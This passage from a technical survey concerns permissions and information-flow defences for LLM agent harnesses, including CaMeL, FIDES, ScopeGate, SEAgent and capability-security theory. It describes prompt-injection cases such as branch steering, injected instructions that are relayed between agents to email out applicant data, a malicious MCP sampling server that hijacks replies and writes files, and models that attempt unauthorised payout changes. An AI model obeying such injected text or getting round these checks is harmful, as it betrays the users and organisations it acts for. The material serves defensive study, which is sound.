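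A CaMeL program can also choose between steps according to such an answer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes branch steering, an attack in which false information sends the program down a branch that the planning model wrote for a different situation. The attacker can't add an action but can influence which of the existing ones runs. The problem grows with the number of branches. The paper applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planning model has to prepare for pop-ups and failed clicks it can't see. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 on simpler office tasks. The paper also tests two ways of cross-checking the quarantined model's reports, and attacks got past both.

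### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. It also injects instructions into the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | No defence | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
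|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Weighted by the number of tasks, the average completion rate is about 82% without a defence and 52% with FIDES. Better models reduced this loss. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

In the security tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. With FIDES's policies switched off, 21 succeeded because nothing stopped the main model from opening a variable and acting on its contents. With the policies on, none succeeded, but Costa and colleagues had excluded some cases that the benchmark counted as successes, including Slack messages that their policy permitted. So the result shows that no attack broke the policy, although injected text still had some effect. The tests did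 not include enforced narrow output, so they provide no evidence for the yes-or-no exception.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but later teams found that it reduced task completion more than first reported. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. For comparison, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that undefended agents completed between 73% and 89% of the tasks on four of the five models they tested. The teams used different set-ups, and CaMeL is sensitive to such differences. Its planning model needs the exact format of each tool's results in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add those formats to the tool descriptions before CaMeL performed reasonably.

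Peters-Gill and colleagues also divided each AgentDojo setting among several specialised agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. Without a defence, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With CaMeL on every agent, those rates fell to 0.5% and 0.4%.

Even without a defence, newer models resisted nearly all the attacks, which succeeded 1.5% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. These results weaken the case for accepting CaMeL's drawbacks, but they understate the risk, because attackers who can adapt succeed more often than the fixed attacks in a benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites work from late 2025 in which Nasr and colleagues got past more than a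 dozen defences that rely on training or filtering.

Both designs also add time and expense. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL ran significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defences, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool requests. In Foerster and colleagues' computer-use tests, CaMeL used 1.88 times as much text as the undefended agent and FIDES 29.6 times as much, because FIDES calls the planning model at every step with the full history. FIDES's overhead is much smaller on short tasks. By Kolluri and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it costs roughly 1.6 to 4.3 times as much as an ordinary agent with labels, or about 1.5 to 3.3 US cents a task.

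### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the original CaMeL paper, showed that it can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In their test, an orchestrator collected job applicants' details from a database agent and told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The orchestrator's program put the summary into the text of that instruction, and the notification agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request. Its planning model therefore read text from the database, including an injected instruction to email the details to someone else, and added that step to the agent's program.

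Each agent had followed its own rules, but no label passed from one agent to the next. Similarly, OpenClaw once stored messages from other sessions as if the user had typed them. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that if agents can pass tool results along in their instructions, any system with two or more agents and one untrusted tool has some request that exposes this problem.

Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each instruction into a message that the receiving agent's planning model reads and a set of variables that it can't read. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their tags when they move between agents. With this change, no attack succeeded in the same benchmark. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the repair lowered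 it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures came from committing to a program before seeing the data.

The tags can also be wrong. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influence. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, `urgent` keeps its trusted tag, even though its value depends on the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that their version inherits this fault, but say it lies in the interpreter, which needs better tracking, and not in the rule for passing messages.

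### Wrong values that the policy allows

A quarantined model has no tools, but it can still return a wrong answer of the right type. In the invoice example, a misleading email might make it return the address of another person in the accounts team. That person is allowed to read the invoice, so the policy would allow the call and the file would go to the wrong colleague. The problem is worse for free text, because almost any summary has the right type.

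Debenedetti and colleagues designed their policies to limit where a wrong value can go, and they do not claim to have solved prompt injection. Costa and colleagues similarly acknowledge that an email could cause the isolated model to produce an empty summary, and they suggest a stricter policy that requires trusted arguments as well as a trusted decision. That policy would stop the wrong summary, but it would also stop the agent from sending any summary of an outside email without approval. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong value could do. A poor summary is usually tolerable, but the account number for a payment should come from the user or from a record that strangers can't edit.

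### How many approvals the labels require

Because combined labels only become more restrictive, a long task tends to end up untrusted, and most of its actions may then need approval.

Kolluri and colleagues, from the team behind FIDES, reply that earlier tests made an unfair comparison. The tests gave FIDES no human approvals, but compared it with an undefended agent that could take any action. Many real agents need a person's approval for consequential actions, so the researchers gave every agent that option and counted how often it was necessary. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the main model knows the labels and policies and can plan around them. These are their results on AgentDojo with GPT-5:

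| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Tasks completed with any number of approvals | Total approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7 |

Much of the problem therefore comes from planning that ignores the labels. Prudentia avoids opening variables it doesn't need, and it can ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can read the list once and mark it as trusted, and the agent can then do all ten without further prompts.

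Endorsement depends on a single decision by the user. If they skim the email and miss an injected instruction, the system treats that instruction as trusted for the rest of the task. Ten separate prompts would have given them ten chances to notice it. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these prompts to future work.

Prudentia would show far fewer prompts to a user who now approves every consequential action, but probably more to one whose harness uses an approval model and already shows few. AgentDojo's tasks are short, and neither team tested a coding agent that reads web pages and makes hundreds of tool calls. Such an agent would have many more occasions to open a variable.

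### Who writes the labels and policies

Both designs require someone to decide which data to trust and what each tool may do with it. Debenedetti and colleagues list "users needing to codify and specify security policies and maintain them" among CaMeL's limitations. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this, and says he still finds Amazon's permission system confusing after two decades of work on application security.

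The FIDES tests avoided the hardest part of labelling data. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. A company labelling its own data could not arrange this. They suggest that in practice a harness could infer some labels, for instance by taking an email's permitted readers from its recipient list. It could also mark a document as trusted if a classifier finds no injection in it, though they warn that this can weaken the guarantee. The classifier would be another auxiliary call whose output grants authority, and it would have the same weakness as an approval model.

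Other researchers have tried to make the policies easier to write and check. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) attach fixed attributes to each agent, tool and database, so that one rule can cover many of them. Their system also traces how information moves between agents, and it blocked every attack in their tests. Nikolaou and colleagues check a CaMeL program before any of its tools run. If a security team's policy requires approval to disconnect a computer from the network, and the program has no approval step, the check fails. The planning model then receives a description of the failure and can correct the program.

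Nikolaou and colleagues also use a model to turn the user's request into formal rules. Ordinary code rejects any rule that names a nonexistent tool, but it can't detect a valid rule that misstates what the user wanted. Willison hopes instead for well-chosen defaults. Such defaults did more to protect the GitHub workflows that Wang and colleagues examined than the developers' own checks did.

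## What capability security says about passing on authority

CaMeL and FIDES track where each value came from because a program that acts for several people can use one person's rights to carry out another's wishes. Security engineers faced this problem with the shared computers of the 1970s, and much of their theory applies to model calls.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for protecting data on a computer with many users. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with the fewest rights the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a right.

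Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Most auxiliary calls are a kind of maintenance. The principle also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, which OpenClaw lacked when it stored other sessions' messages as the user's. Saltzer and Schroeder distrust systems that reuse the result of an earlier check, because someone's rights may have changed since. Hermes has this weakness when a running session keeps a permission that the user has removed.

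Under fail-safe defaults, another of the eight principles, a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually locks someone out, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access lets someone in, and probably nobody notices. OpenClaw's unsandboxed child sessions went wrong in the second way.

Saltzer and Schroeder offer the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one may still be safe, but it needs a closer look.

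### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. It describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

A user of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file to receive the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

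Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse output file names in its own home directory, but someone might have legitimate access to a file there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but other files were sensitive too. Tymshare's rule for when a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

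The engineers then let the compiler specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's for each file. That would have stopped the overwriting, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection.

Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. ServiceNow's record-management agent had the same problem when it used the administrator's rights to open a restricted ticket that another ticket's author had named.

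Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access a particular object. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the output file. A user with no right to write to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

### Why a name should carry the right to use it

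Most systems instead keep an access control list for each object, naming who may use it. When a program gives an object's name, the system checks whether the program's user is on the list. The name and the right to use the object therefore reach the system separately and may come from different people. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that this separation tends to produce confused deputies.

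They use the term ambient authority for rights that a program exercises without selecting them, and compare it to a door that opens by itself for anyone deemed worthy. Many agents work this way. The model returns a file path or a ticket number, and the dispatcher applies whatever rights the session has. If ServiceNow had required users to attach a ticket reference instead of typing a ticket number, the attacker could have attached only references to tickets that their own account could open.

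In the systems that Miller and colleagues recommend, a program can also contact another program only if it holds a capability for it, and can pass on rights only to programs it can contact. ServiceNow's Orchestrator gave each agent a route to every discoverable agent on its team. Under the stricter rule, the categorising agent could have recruited the record-management agent only if someone had given it a capability for that agent.

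### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

Agents make chains of calls, so a harness also needs a rule for how authority passes from one call to the next. It could pass a token whose authority each holder can restrict further but never widen. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed such a token for web services and called it a macaroon. A holder can add conditions on how, when and where someone may use the macaroon, and then hand it on (Hacking Distributed blog, 2014).

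Suppose a harness has a macaroon for a model provider, and needs to pay for a title call. It adds two conditions:

```
s0 = HMAC(K, token identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "small model only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "expires at 14:05")
```

HMAC turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. `K` is a secret known only to the provider, and each code becomes the key for the next line. The narrowed token contains the identifier, both conditions and `s2`. Its holder can add a third condition by using `s2` as a key, but can't remove the second, because that would require `s1`. The provider uses `K` to recompute the chain, then checks that every condition holds.

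The harness can attenuate the token without contacting the provider. But this adds no protection if the code that makes the title call can also read the original token. Attenuation also doesn't limit what the main loop does with a call's output.

### Checking every caller

The stack is a computer's list of functions that have started but not finished. Java and Microsoft's .NET used it for security, in a method called stack inspection. Before a sensitive operation, the system checked that every function on the stack had the right to perform it. A function could therefore use only the rights that it and all its callers shared.

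*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) gives the example of an applet, a small program from a website, that is not allowed to delete files. The applet calls a clean-up function in a trusted library and passes it the name of a password file. The library is allowed to delete any file, but the system refuses because the applet is still on the call stack. The library's developers did not have to write a check. A similar rule for agent sessions would have kept OpenClaw's child sessions in their parents' sandbox, if the harness counted the parent as a caller.

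Trusted code could override the check for a particular operation, but Abadi and Fournet report that most programmers found the effects hard to predict, and that some replaced the check with a faster but riskier one. In 2021, Java's developers decided to phase out the Security Manager, which enforced these permissions. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) explains that server programs rarely used it and that it took a lot of work to maintain. Java has since disabled it permanently, according to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*.

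### Counting code that has already finished

Stack inspection also has a gap, which Abadi and Fournet show by reversing the example. A trusted program calls an untrusted plug-in to get the name of a temporary file. The plug-in returns the name of the password file and finishes, so it leaves the stack. When the trusted program then tries to delete the file, the system allows it because it finds only trusted code on the stack.

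Their alternative, history-based access control, keeps a record of current rights. Whenever a piece of code runs, the system reduces that record to the rights that the code also has:

```
new rights = old rights ∩ rights of the code that runs
```

The symbol ∩ means "what both sets contain". The program doesn't automatically regain its rights when the plug-in finishes, so it can no longer delete the file.

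Like the plug-in, a summarizer returns before its text does any harm. The table applies both rules to the coding session described at the start, assuming that the main loop may read and edit files and that the harness gives read-only permission to a call that reads a stranger's web page.

| Step | Rights under stack inspection | Rights under history-based control |
|---|---|---|
| The main loop starts | Read, edit | Read, edit |
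| The page-reading call runs | Read | Read |
| The page-reading call returns its answer | Read, edit | Read |
| The main loop proposes an edit based on the answer | Edit allowed | Edit refused |

According to Banerjee and Naumann, stack inspection protects a trusted function from the code that calls it, while history-based control also protects a caller from the functions it calls. An agent's main loop needs the second kind of protection whenever it uses the output of an auxiliary call.

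Abadi and Fournet also cover parallel work. A new thread starts with its parent's current rights, and when two threads join, the result keeps only the rights that both still have. In an agent system, a spawned session would start with its parent's remaining rights, and a parent that accepted the session's result would lose any rights the session had lost. Abadi and Fournet advise caution about memory that several threads can change. Bedrock's stored summaries need similar care because they outlast the sessions that produced them. The harness would have to store the reduced rights with each summary and apply them when a later session loads it.

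The rule is safe, but Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann note that it can stop code that does have permission to run. In the last row of the table, for example, it blocks an edit the user wanted. FIDES has the same problem once a conversation becomes untrusted, so any practical version of the rule needs a way to restore rights.

### When a component may grant more than its caller held

In rights amplification, the legitimate exception to attenuation, a component does something for a caller that the caller could not do directly. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a database that reveals statistics about a group but no individual's record. Suppose an employee may learn the average salary at a company but not any individual's salary. The program that calculates the average has to read every salary, so it needs rights that the employee lacks. The program is safe only if the employee can't make it use those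 rights for anything else.

Abadi and Fournet describe two ways to write such exceptions:

- **Grant** is for trusted code that acts for a less trusted caller. The code checks the situation, adds specific rights, performs the operation and gives the rights up again.
- **Accept** is for trusted code that has used a less trusted component. The code checks the result, takes responsibility for it and restores rights that it had before.

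In both cases the code can never obtain more rights than its own maximum. A policy can also prohibit anyone from restoring certain rights. Each exception is an explicit step in the code, so a reviewer can find it.

The narrow exception that would let Open WebUI write titles with a model users can't select is a Grant. Sorting issues by label fits Accept, because ordinary code can check that the model's reply is on the list of labels before the workflow adds one. Code can't check a free-text summary this way, so a harness that restores full rights after reading one skips the check that makes Accept safe.

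An approval model also works like a Grant. It is the riskiest form of amplification described here because its check is a model's judgement of a command, and an attacker may have written that command.

### An audit of three agent libraries

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether common agent libraries practise complete mediation. In the title, "capability" means a tool the model can request, not an unforgeable reference. A capability gate determines which tools are available, while authorisation determines whether a particular call may run with its actual arguments. For example, a gate may make a refund tool available, and a format check may confirm that the amount is a number, but neither establishes that this customer is owed this money.

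The audit covered specific versions of the public code for LangChain and LlamaIndex, two libraries for building agents, and for a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. It also covered LangGraph, LangChain's companion library.

| Library | What it checks by default | What it does not check |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists; the arguments usually have the right format | Whether this call may use these values |
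| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | Whether this call may use these values |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The developer has listed the action; the account key permits it | Whether the amount, customer or payment is right |

Developers can add their own checks, including human approval in LangChain and LlamaIndex. Mellafe Zuvic therefore calls the gap a default that needs strengthening, not a vulnerability. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote servers, which may perform additional checks.

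To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran it against a simulated payment system, and a similar test worked in LlamaIndex. Mellafe Zuvic then put a checking program called ScopeGate in front of the tool. ScopeGate uses no model, and tests each call in order:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Each restricted argument, such as an account number, must be on a list of permitted values.
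3. An amount of money must be a real number between zero and a set limit.
4. A call that needs protection against accidental repetition must come with a unique reference from a trusted source.
5. ScopeGate refuses anything that fails a test or causes an error.

ScopeGate refused the payout change because the attacker's account was not on the list. It also refused all 48 calls in a set of disguised or malformed requests. That set had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which refused amounts above the limit but let through the special value "not a number" because it never counts as greater than anything. The corrected version accepts only amounts inside the range, following the principle of fail-safe defaults.

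In another test, a model attacked ScopeGate over 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorised requests, and none succeeded. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test of ordinary use, but ten is too few to show how often it would interrupt real work.

These results are convincing for payments, where a company knows its account numbers in advance, but a coding agent's shell commands are much harder to list beforehand.

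Mellafe Zuvic also reports that when an injected instruction appeared to be part of the user's task, 12 cheaper models attempted unauthorised actions 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted the action in 98% of trials, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. These results come from one researcher's benchmark, and some flagship models also did badly. Still, the difference matters for auxiliary calls because harnesses often use cheaper models for them.

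### Letting a model extend the policy

Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of ScopeGate's policy may come from a model, even indirectly, because injected text that changes a request could also change the rule. A person therefore has to anticipate every legitimate call.

*ToolFence* describes a less strict arrangement. When an agent needs something outside its existing permissions, an auxiliary call can grant a new one. The model in that call receives the user's request and a description of where each argument must come from. For example, a recipient may have to appear word for word in the user's request, or come from a particular tool's output. The model doesn't see the proposed values, so an attacker can't reach it through text in a recipient field. It is instructed to refuse permissions that would let the agent invent a recipient or an amount. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against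 the new permission before running it.

This amplifies authority more carefully than a plain approval model does, because the model reads less hostile text and its decision is not the last check. But a mistaken grant can cover several later calls, rather than the single call that a mistaken approval may cover.

### Mandatory access control for agents

ScopeGate checks a call's arguments but doesn't record what the agent has read. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which does record this. It uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces central rules that the programs it controls can't change.

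The SEAgent paper defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request, which turns least privilege into a test. Nobody knows that minimum in advance, so SEAgent approximates it with labels. It labels each tool by whether it acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the action is. It also labels whether the tool's results are trustworthy and whether they contain personal data.

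SEAgent builds a graph of the task and adds a link whenever information passes between users, agents, tools and databases. Before a tool runs, SEAgent searches the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks every path from an unverified external source to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. The path remains in the graph after the source has finished, so the check is a form of history-based control.

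In one case study, a malicious search agent asks a trusted agent to unlock the user's front door. The trusted agent is allowed to unlock it, but SEAgent detects the path from the search agent to the lock and blocks the request. Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent against confused deputy attacks only through such case studies, because they found no large benchmark. They tested it against injected instructions on AgentDojo, where attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time on an undefended agent and never with SEAgent.

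They measured ordinary work on another benchmark, API-Bank, as the percentage of tool calls that matched the correct answer:

| Tools needed for the task | No defence | SEAgent | Harmless tasks that SEAgent blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 5.1% |

SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which is poor advice for a site that almost anyone can edit. The low false-alarm rate probably depends on the tasks, since an agent that reads web pages before it edits files could trigger the same rule far more often.

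SEAgent also allows any action that no rule forbids, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults. A wrong label can therefore let through an action that should be blocked, without anyone noticing. In the tests, a model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

For auxiliary calls, the most useful part of SEAgent's design is its memory. SEAgent clears the agent's context and the graph after each of the user's requests. When the next request arrives, a memory model selects which stored messages and tool results to bring back, but can't rewrite them. Each one returns with its links in the graph, so text from a web page is still identified as such. In Bedrock, by contrast, the summarizing call could make a stranger's words look like the user's goal.

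Selecting entries can reduce accuracy. With the memory turned on, accuracy on two-tool tasks fell from 74.4% to 50.0%, although it rose slightly on one-tool tasks and by 11 percentage points on the longest tasks. In longer conversations among several agents, SEAgent reduced the text the models processed by 32% on travel tasks and 39% on mortgage tasks. Its policy checks took about six milliseconds or less on average, so speed, which was a concern with stack inspection, is hardly a concern for agents.

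### Where the comparison with programs fails

Hardy's compiler wrote to the wrong file, but no input could have made it email the billing records to anyone, because its code had no step for sending email. A model, however, doesn't follow a fixed set of steps. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of text, and any part of that sequence can change what it does next.

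Miller and colleagues explain that nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so a program can't acquire a right just by reading a file. A harness can do the same with permissions by storing them outside the prompt, but it can't separate instructions from data once both are in the prompt.

Hardy's solution is weaker when a model holds the capabilities. A compiler with two capabilities uses each for the right purpose because a programmer wrote the code that way, but a model with references to the user's file and a stranger's file may confuse them, especially if the stranger's file contains text that encourages this. Making two calls, each with one reference, and using ordinary code to route the results is safer.

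History-based control needs a change too. Abadi and Fournet assign rights to code by its origin, but a summarizing call may use the same model and instructions every time. The text it reads varies, so the harness has to assign rights to that text. The answer then takes on the restrictions of everything in the prompt, as in FIDES.

Tokens such as macaroons don't belong in a prompt. Anyone who obtains one can use it within its conditions, and injected text might make the model copy it into a web request. The harness should keep the token and give the model a short name for it. Names could bring back Hardy's problem, but Unix solves this with file descriptors. A program asks for "file 3", and the system looks up that number in a table belonging to that program alone. Miller and colleagues consider these descriptors close to true capabilities. A harness could likewise give each model call its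 own table of files, tools and recipients. Injected text could still make the model pick the wrong entry, but the dispatcher couldn't look up anything outside the table.

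## A permission rule for every model call, compared with the cases

A rule for passing authority to model calls has to cover jobs as different as naming a chat and approving a deletion. The table compares seven products by the kind of call, the part of authority at issue, the type of failure, and where the repair or restriction is applied.

| Product | Kind of call | Part of authority | Failure type | Where the repair or restriction sits |
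|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI | Background tasks, such as titles and merged answers | Models and credentials | Escape | In the function that sends the request, after it picks the model |
| OpenCode | Titles, summaries and compaction | Tools | Possible over-inheritance by compaction | In each agent's rules, which a user's global rule can loosen |
| OpenClaw | Spawned sessions and messages between them | Tools, including access to the host | Escape; over-trusted output | At session creation, and in a label stored with each message |
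| Cline | Issue sorting | Tools, and through them publishing tokens | Over-inheritance | Cline removed the workflow |
| ServiceNow | Choosing an agent to help | Decisions | Over-trusted output | In settings for teams, supervised tools and roles |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | Session summaries | Decisions | Over-trusted output | In filters and code that developers add |
| Hermes Agent | Command approval and other helper tasks | Decisions and data | Escape from hosting preferences, by design | In deny rules that run before the approval model |

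All of these products had some kind of permissions. The usual problem was that a restriction was attached to something other than the model call, such as a chat route, a session type or a GitHub token, and the call could bypass it.

The products differ most in who has to act. The developers of Open WebUI and OpenClaw made their fixes in code, so anyone who upgrades gets them. ServiceNow and AWS left much of the work to administrators and developers, so an installation that nobody has configured carefully may still be exposed. The cases also differ in severity. Only Cline's involved known misuse, while the OpenCode and Hermes rows mostly describe documented designs.

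### The two-part rule

The following rule is a synthesis. It combines the shrinking rights of history-based access control with the labels used in FIDES, and adds a fixed allowance for each job:

```
authority of a call = parent's authority ∩ user's rights ∩ allowance for the job
label of its output = label of its least trusted input
```

The parent's authority is everything the parent may use or pass on, and the two can differ. An OpenCode controller that only starts other agents may pass on the right to edit files even though it has no use for that right itself. An agent in plan mode may not pass on that right, because plan mode's ban on edits applies to the whole task.

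The user is the person the call runs for. If several people have steered the agent, the safest reading is that the call has only the rights they all share.

The allowance is a list that the harness's developers write for each kind of call. It covers all four parts of authority: tools, models and credentials, data, and the decisions that may depend on the output. An OpenClaw flaw from March 2026 shows why the first two terms are not enough. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), sandboxed subagents at the bottom of the tree could control their sibling sessions because OpenClaw looked up the target sessions in the parent's scope instead of the subagent's. The parent was entitled to manage those sessions, so a limit based on its authority would have allowed this, whereas a limit based on the subagent's job would have prevented it.

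The first part of the rule is not enough without the second because a call can do harm through its output alone. Even with the smallest possible allowance, the summarizing call in Bedrock could have passed on the web page's instruction, and the main loop would have followed it. The label lets the dispatcher treat the resulting action differently.

Labels alone are not enough either. At Cline, the damage began with a command that ran before the model had returned anything to label. The Open WebUI flaw involved only a user's own prompt and a model the user was not allowed to use, with no hostile text.

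### Twelve tools and five auxiliary calls

For illustration, suppose the main agent in the coding session described at the start has 12 tools. If each of the five auxiliary calls inherits all of them, the session has 60 extra pairs of call and tool in which the dispatcher would run the tool if the call requested it.

| Call | Tools if it inherits everything | Tools under the rule | What it reads | Its output |
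|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 12 | 0 | The user's message | A short text that only the user sees |
| Routing | 12 | 0 | The user's message and the list of handlers | One name from the list |
| Page summary | 12 | 0 | The page and a question about it | Free text, labelled untrusted |
| History summary | 12 | 0 | The session so far | Free text, labelled untrusted |
| Approval | 12 | 1, read-only | The command, the user's messages and project files | Yes or no for one command |
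| Total | 60 | 1 | | |

The user's own instructions should stay outside the history summary, so that they don't take on its untrusted label.

The count omits most of the remaining danger, because the main loop still has all 12 tools and works from the two summaries. Removing the 59 pairs closes one direct route to a tool for each pair, but protection against the indirect routes depends on the labels.

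Under the rule, the migration page's advice to delete old test files reaches the main loop labeled untrusted, and whatever the main loop proposes after reading it is untrusted too. Because the user named the page and requested the fix, a workable policy would let the agent edit project files that the user can restore, without asking each time. It would require approval before the agent deletes the tests, installs a package or sends data to an outside server.

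### A model that has to grant permission

An approval model seems to break the first part of the rule. The main loop may not install a package without approval, so a call that only narrows the main loop's authority cannot permit the installation. The harness needs an explicit exception, a case of rights amplification.

The policy should grant the exception and list the kinds of action a model may approve. The user must have the right to take the action, and deny rules must still apply. Each approval should cover a single run of one exact command.

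The second part of the rule causes a harder problem because it makes the approval model's verdict untrusted, even if the verdict is only a yes or no. The model reads a command that the main loop wrote after reading a stranger's page.

The approval model's "yes" needs more trust than its "no". A "no" only takes authority away, so the harness can accept it whatever the model has read. A "yes" adds authority, but the harness can reasonably accept an untrusted one if the user can undo the action. For any other action, the approval model should be able to refuse but not to approve.

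### Model calls that an outside server requests

Under the Model Context Protocol, the harness normally sends requests to a tool server. A feature called sampling lets the server send a prompt to the harness, which runs it on the user's model and returns the answer. A server that summarizes files can therefore use a model without needing its own account, but the user pays for the call, and a stranger may have written the prompt.

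Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), the current specification, leaves most of the control with the harness. The harness chooses the model, and the server can only state preferences. The harness may change or ignore the server's system prompt, or its request to include text from the conversation, without telling the server. If a server attaches tool definitions to its request, the harness returns the model's tool calls to the server, which runs the tools itself. This doesn't require the harness to expose the main agent's tools.

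The weak point is human review, which the specification recommends but does not require. Full review would also be tiresome. In the specification's example of a question about the weather in two cities, the user approves the request, the tool calls, the follow-up request and the final answer. People who approve nearly every permission prompt in a coding agent are unlikely to read all four approval prompts carefully.

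Security researchers noticed the risk early. Ashkenazi (2025), in *Is your AI safe?*, named sampling as a basis for several new attacks. Unit 42, the team behind the Bedrock test, later built a malicious server and connected it to a coding assistant that it does not name. The server offered to summarize code, and did so, but it also misused sampling in three ways:

- It made the model write a story of about 1,000 words at the user's expense. The user saw only the code summary, because the assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it.
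- It placed an instruction in the model's reply, which became part of the conversation. The assistant then answered the user's later questions in pirate speak.
- It made the assistant write a file to the user's computer. The reply mentioned the file, but in the middle of the summary, where the user would probably miss it.

These tests show that the attacks were possible in one product with a hostile server. Unit 42 notes that other assistants may display or filter replies differently.

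The two-part rule covers all three cases. A sampling call's allowance would specify a permitted model and a cap on length and number of requests, and would include none of the main agent's tools or history. The cap would limit the story's cost but not eliminate it. The reply would carry the server's label, so the harness would treat the pirate instruction as outside text. The empty tool list would stop the sampling call from writing a file, and the label would let the dispatcher block or question a write that the main loop proposed because of the reply.

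Applying the first part requires knowing which request the sampling call belongs to, and the protocol's developers have made this easier. According to the Model Context Protocol guide for Ruby, servers must tie each sampling request to a request from the harness. In the July 2026 version, the server returns its sampling request as an interim response to the harness's call. A server that tries to send one directly gets an error, according to the Model Context Protocol guide for Python.

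The same version deprecates sampling, although the feature will stay in the specification for at least twelve months. Van Gent (2026) explains in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* that few harnesses support sampling and that it is hard to implement correctly. Van Gent also calls it the most security-sensitive of the proposal's three features. The recommended replacement is for servers to call a model provider directly.

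That change protects the user's model account and conversation, but the harness can no longer observe the call. If the main agent sends a source file to a server for summarizing, the server may pass it to a provider that the user's company has not approved. Van Gent writes that deprecation introduces no new security concerns, which is fair as a statement about the protocol, since any server could already pass files on this way. But for a company with a list of approved providers, each server that stops using sampling is another recipient to check. The company's rule has to apply to what the main agent sends to the server, which the dispatcher can still control.

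### How to check a harness

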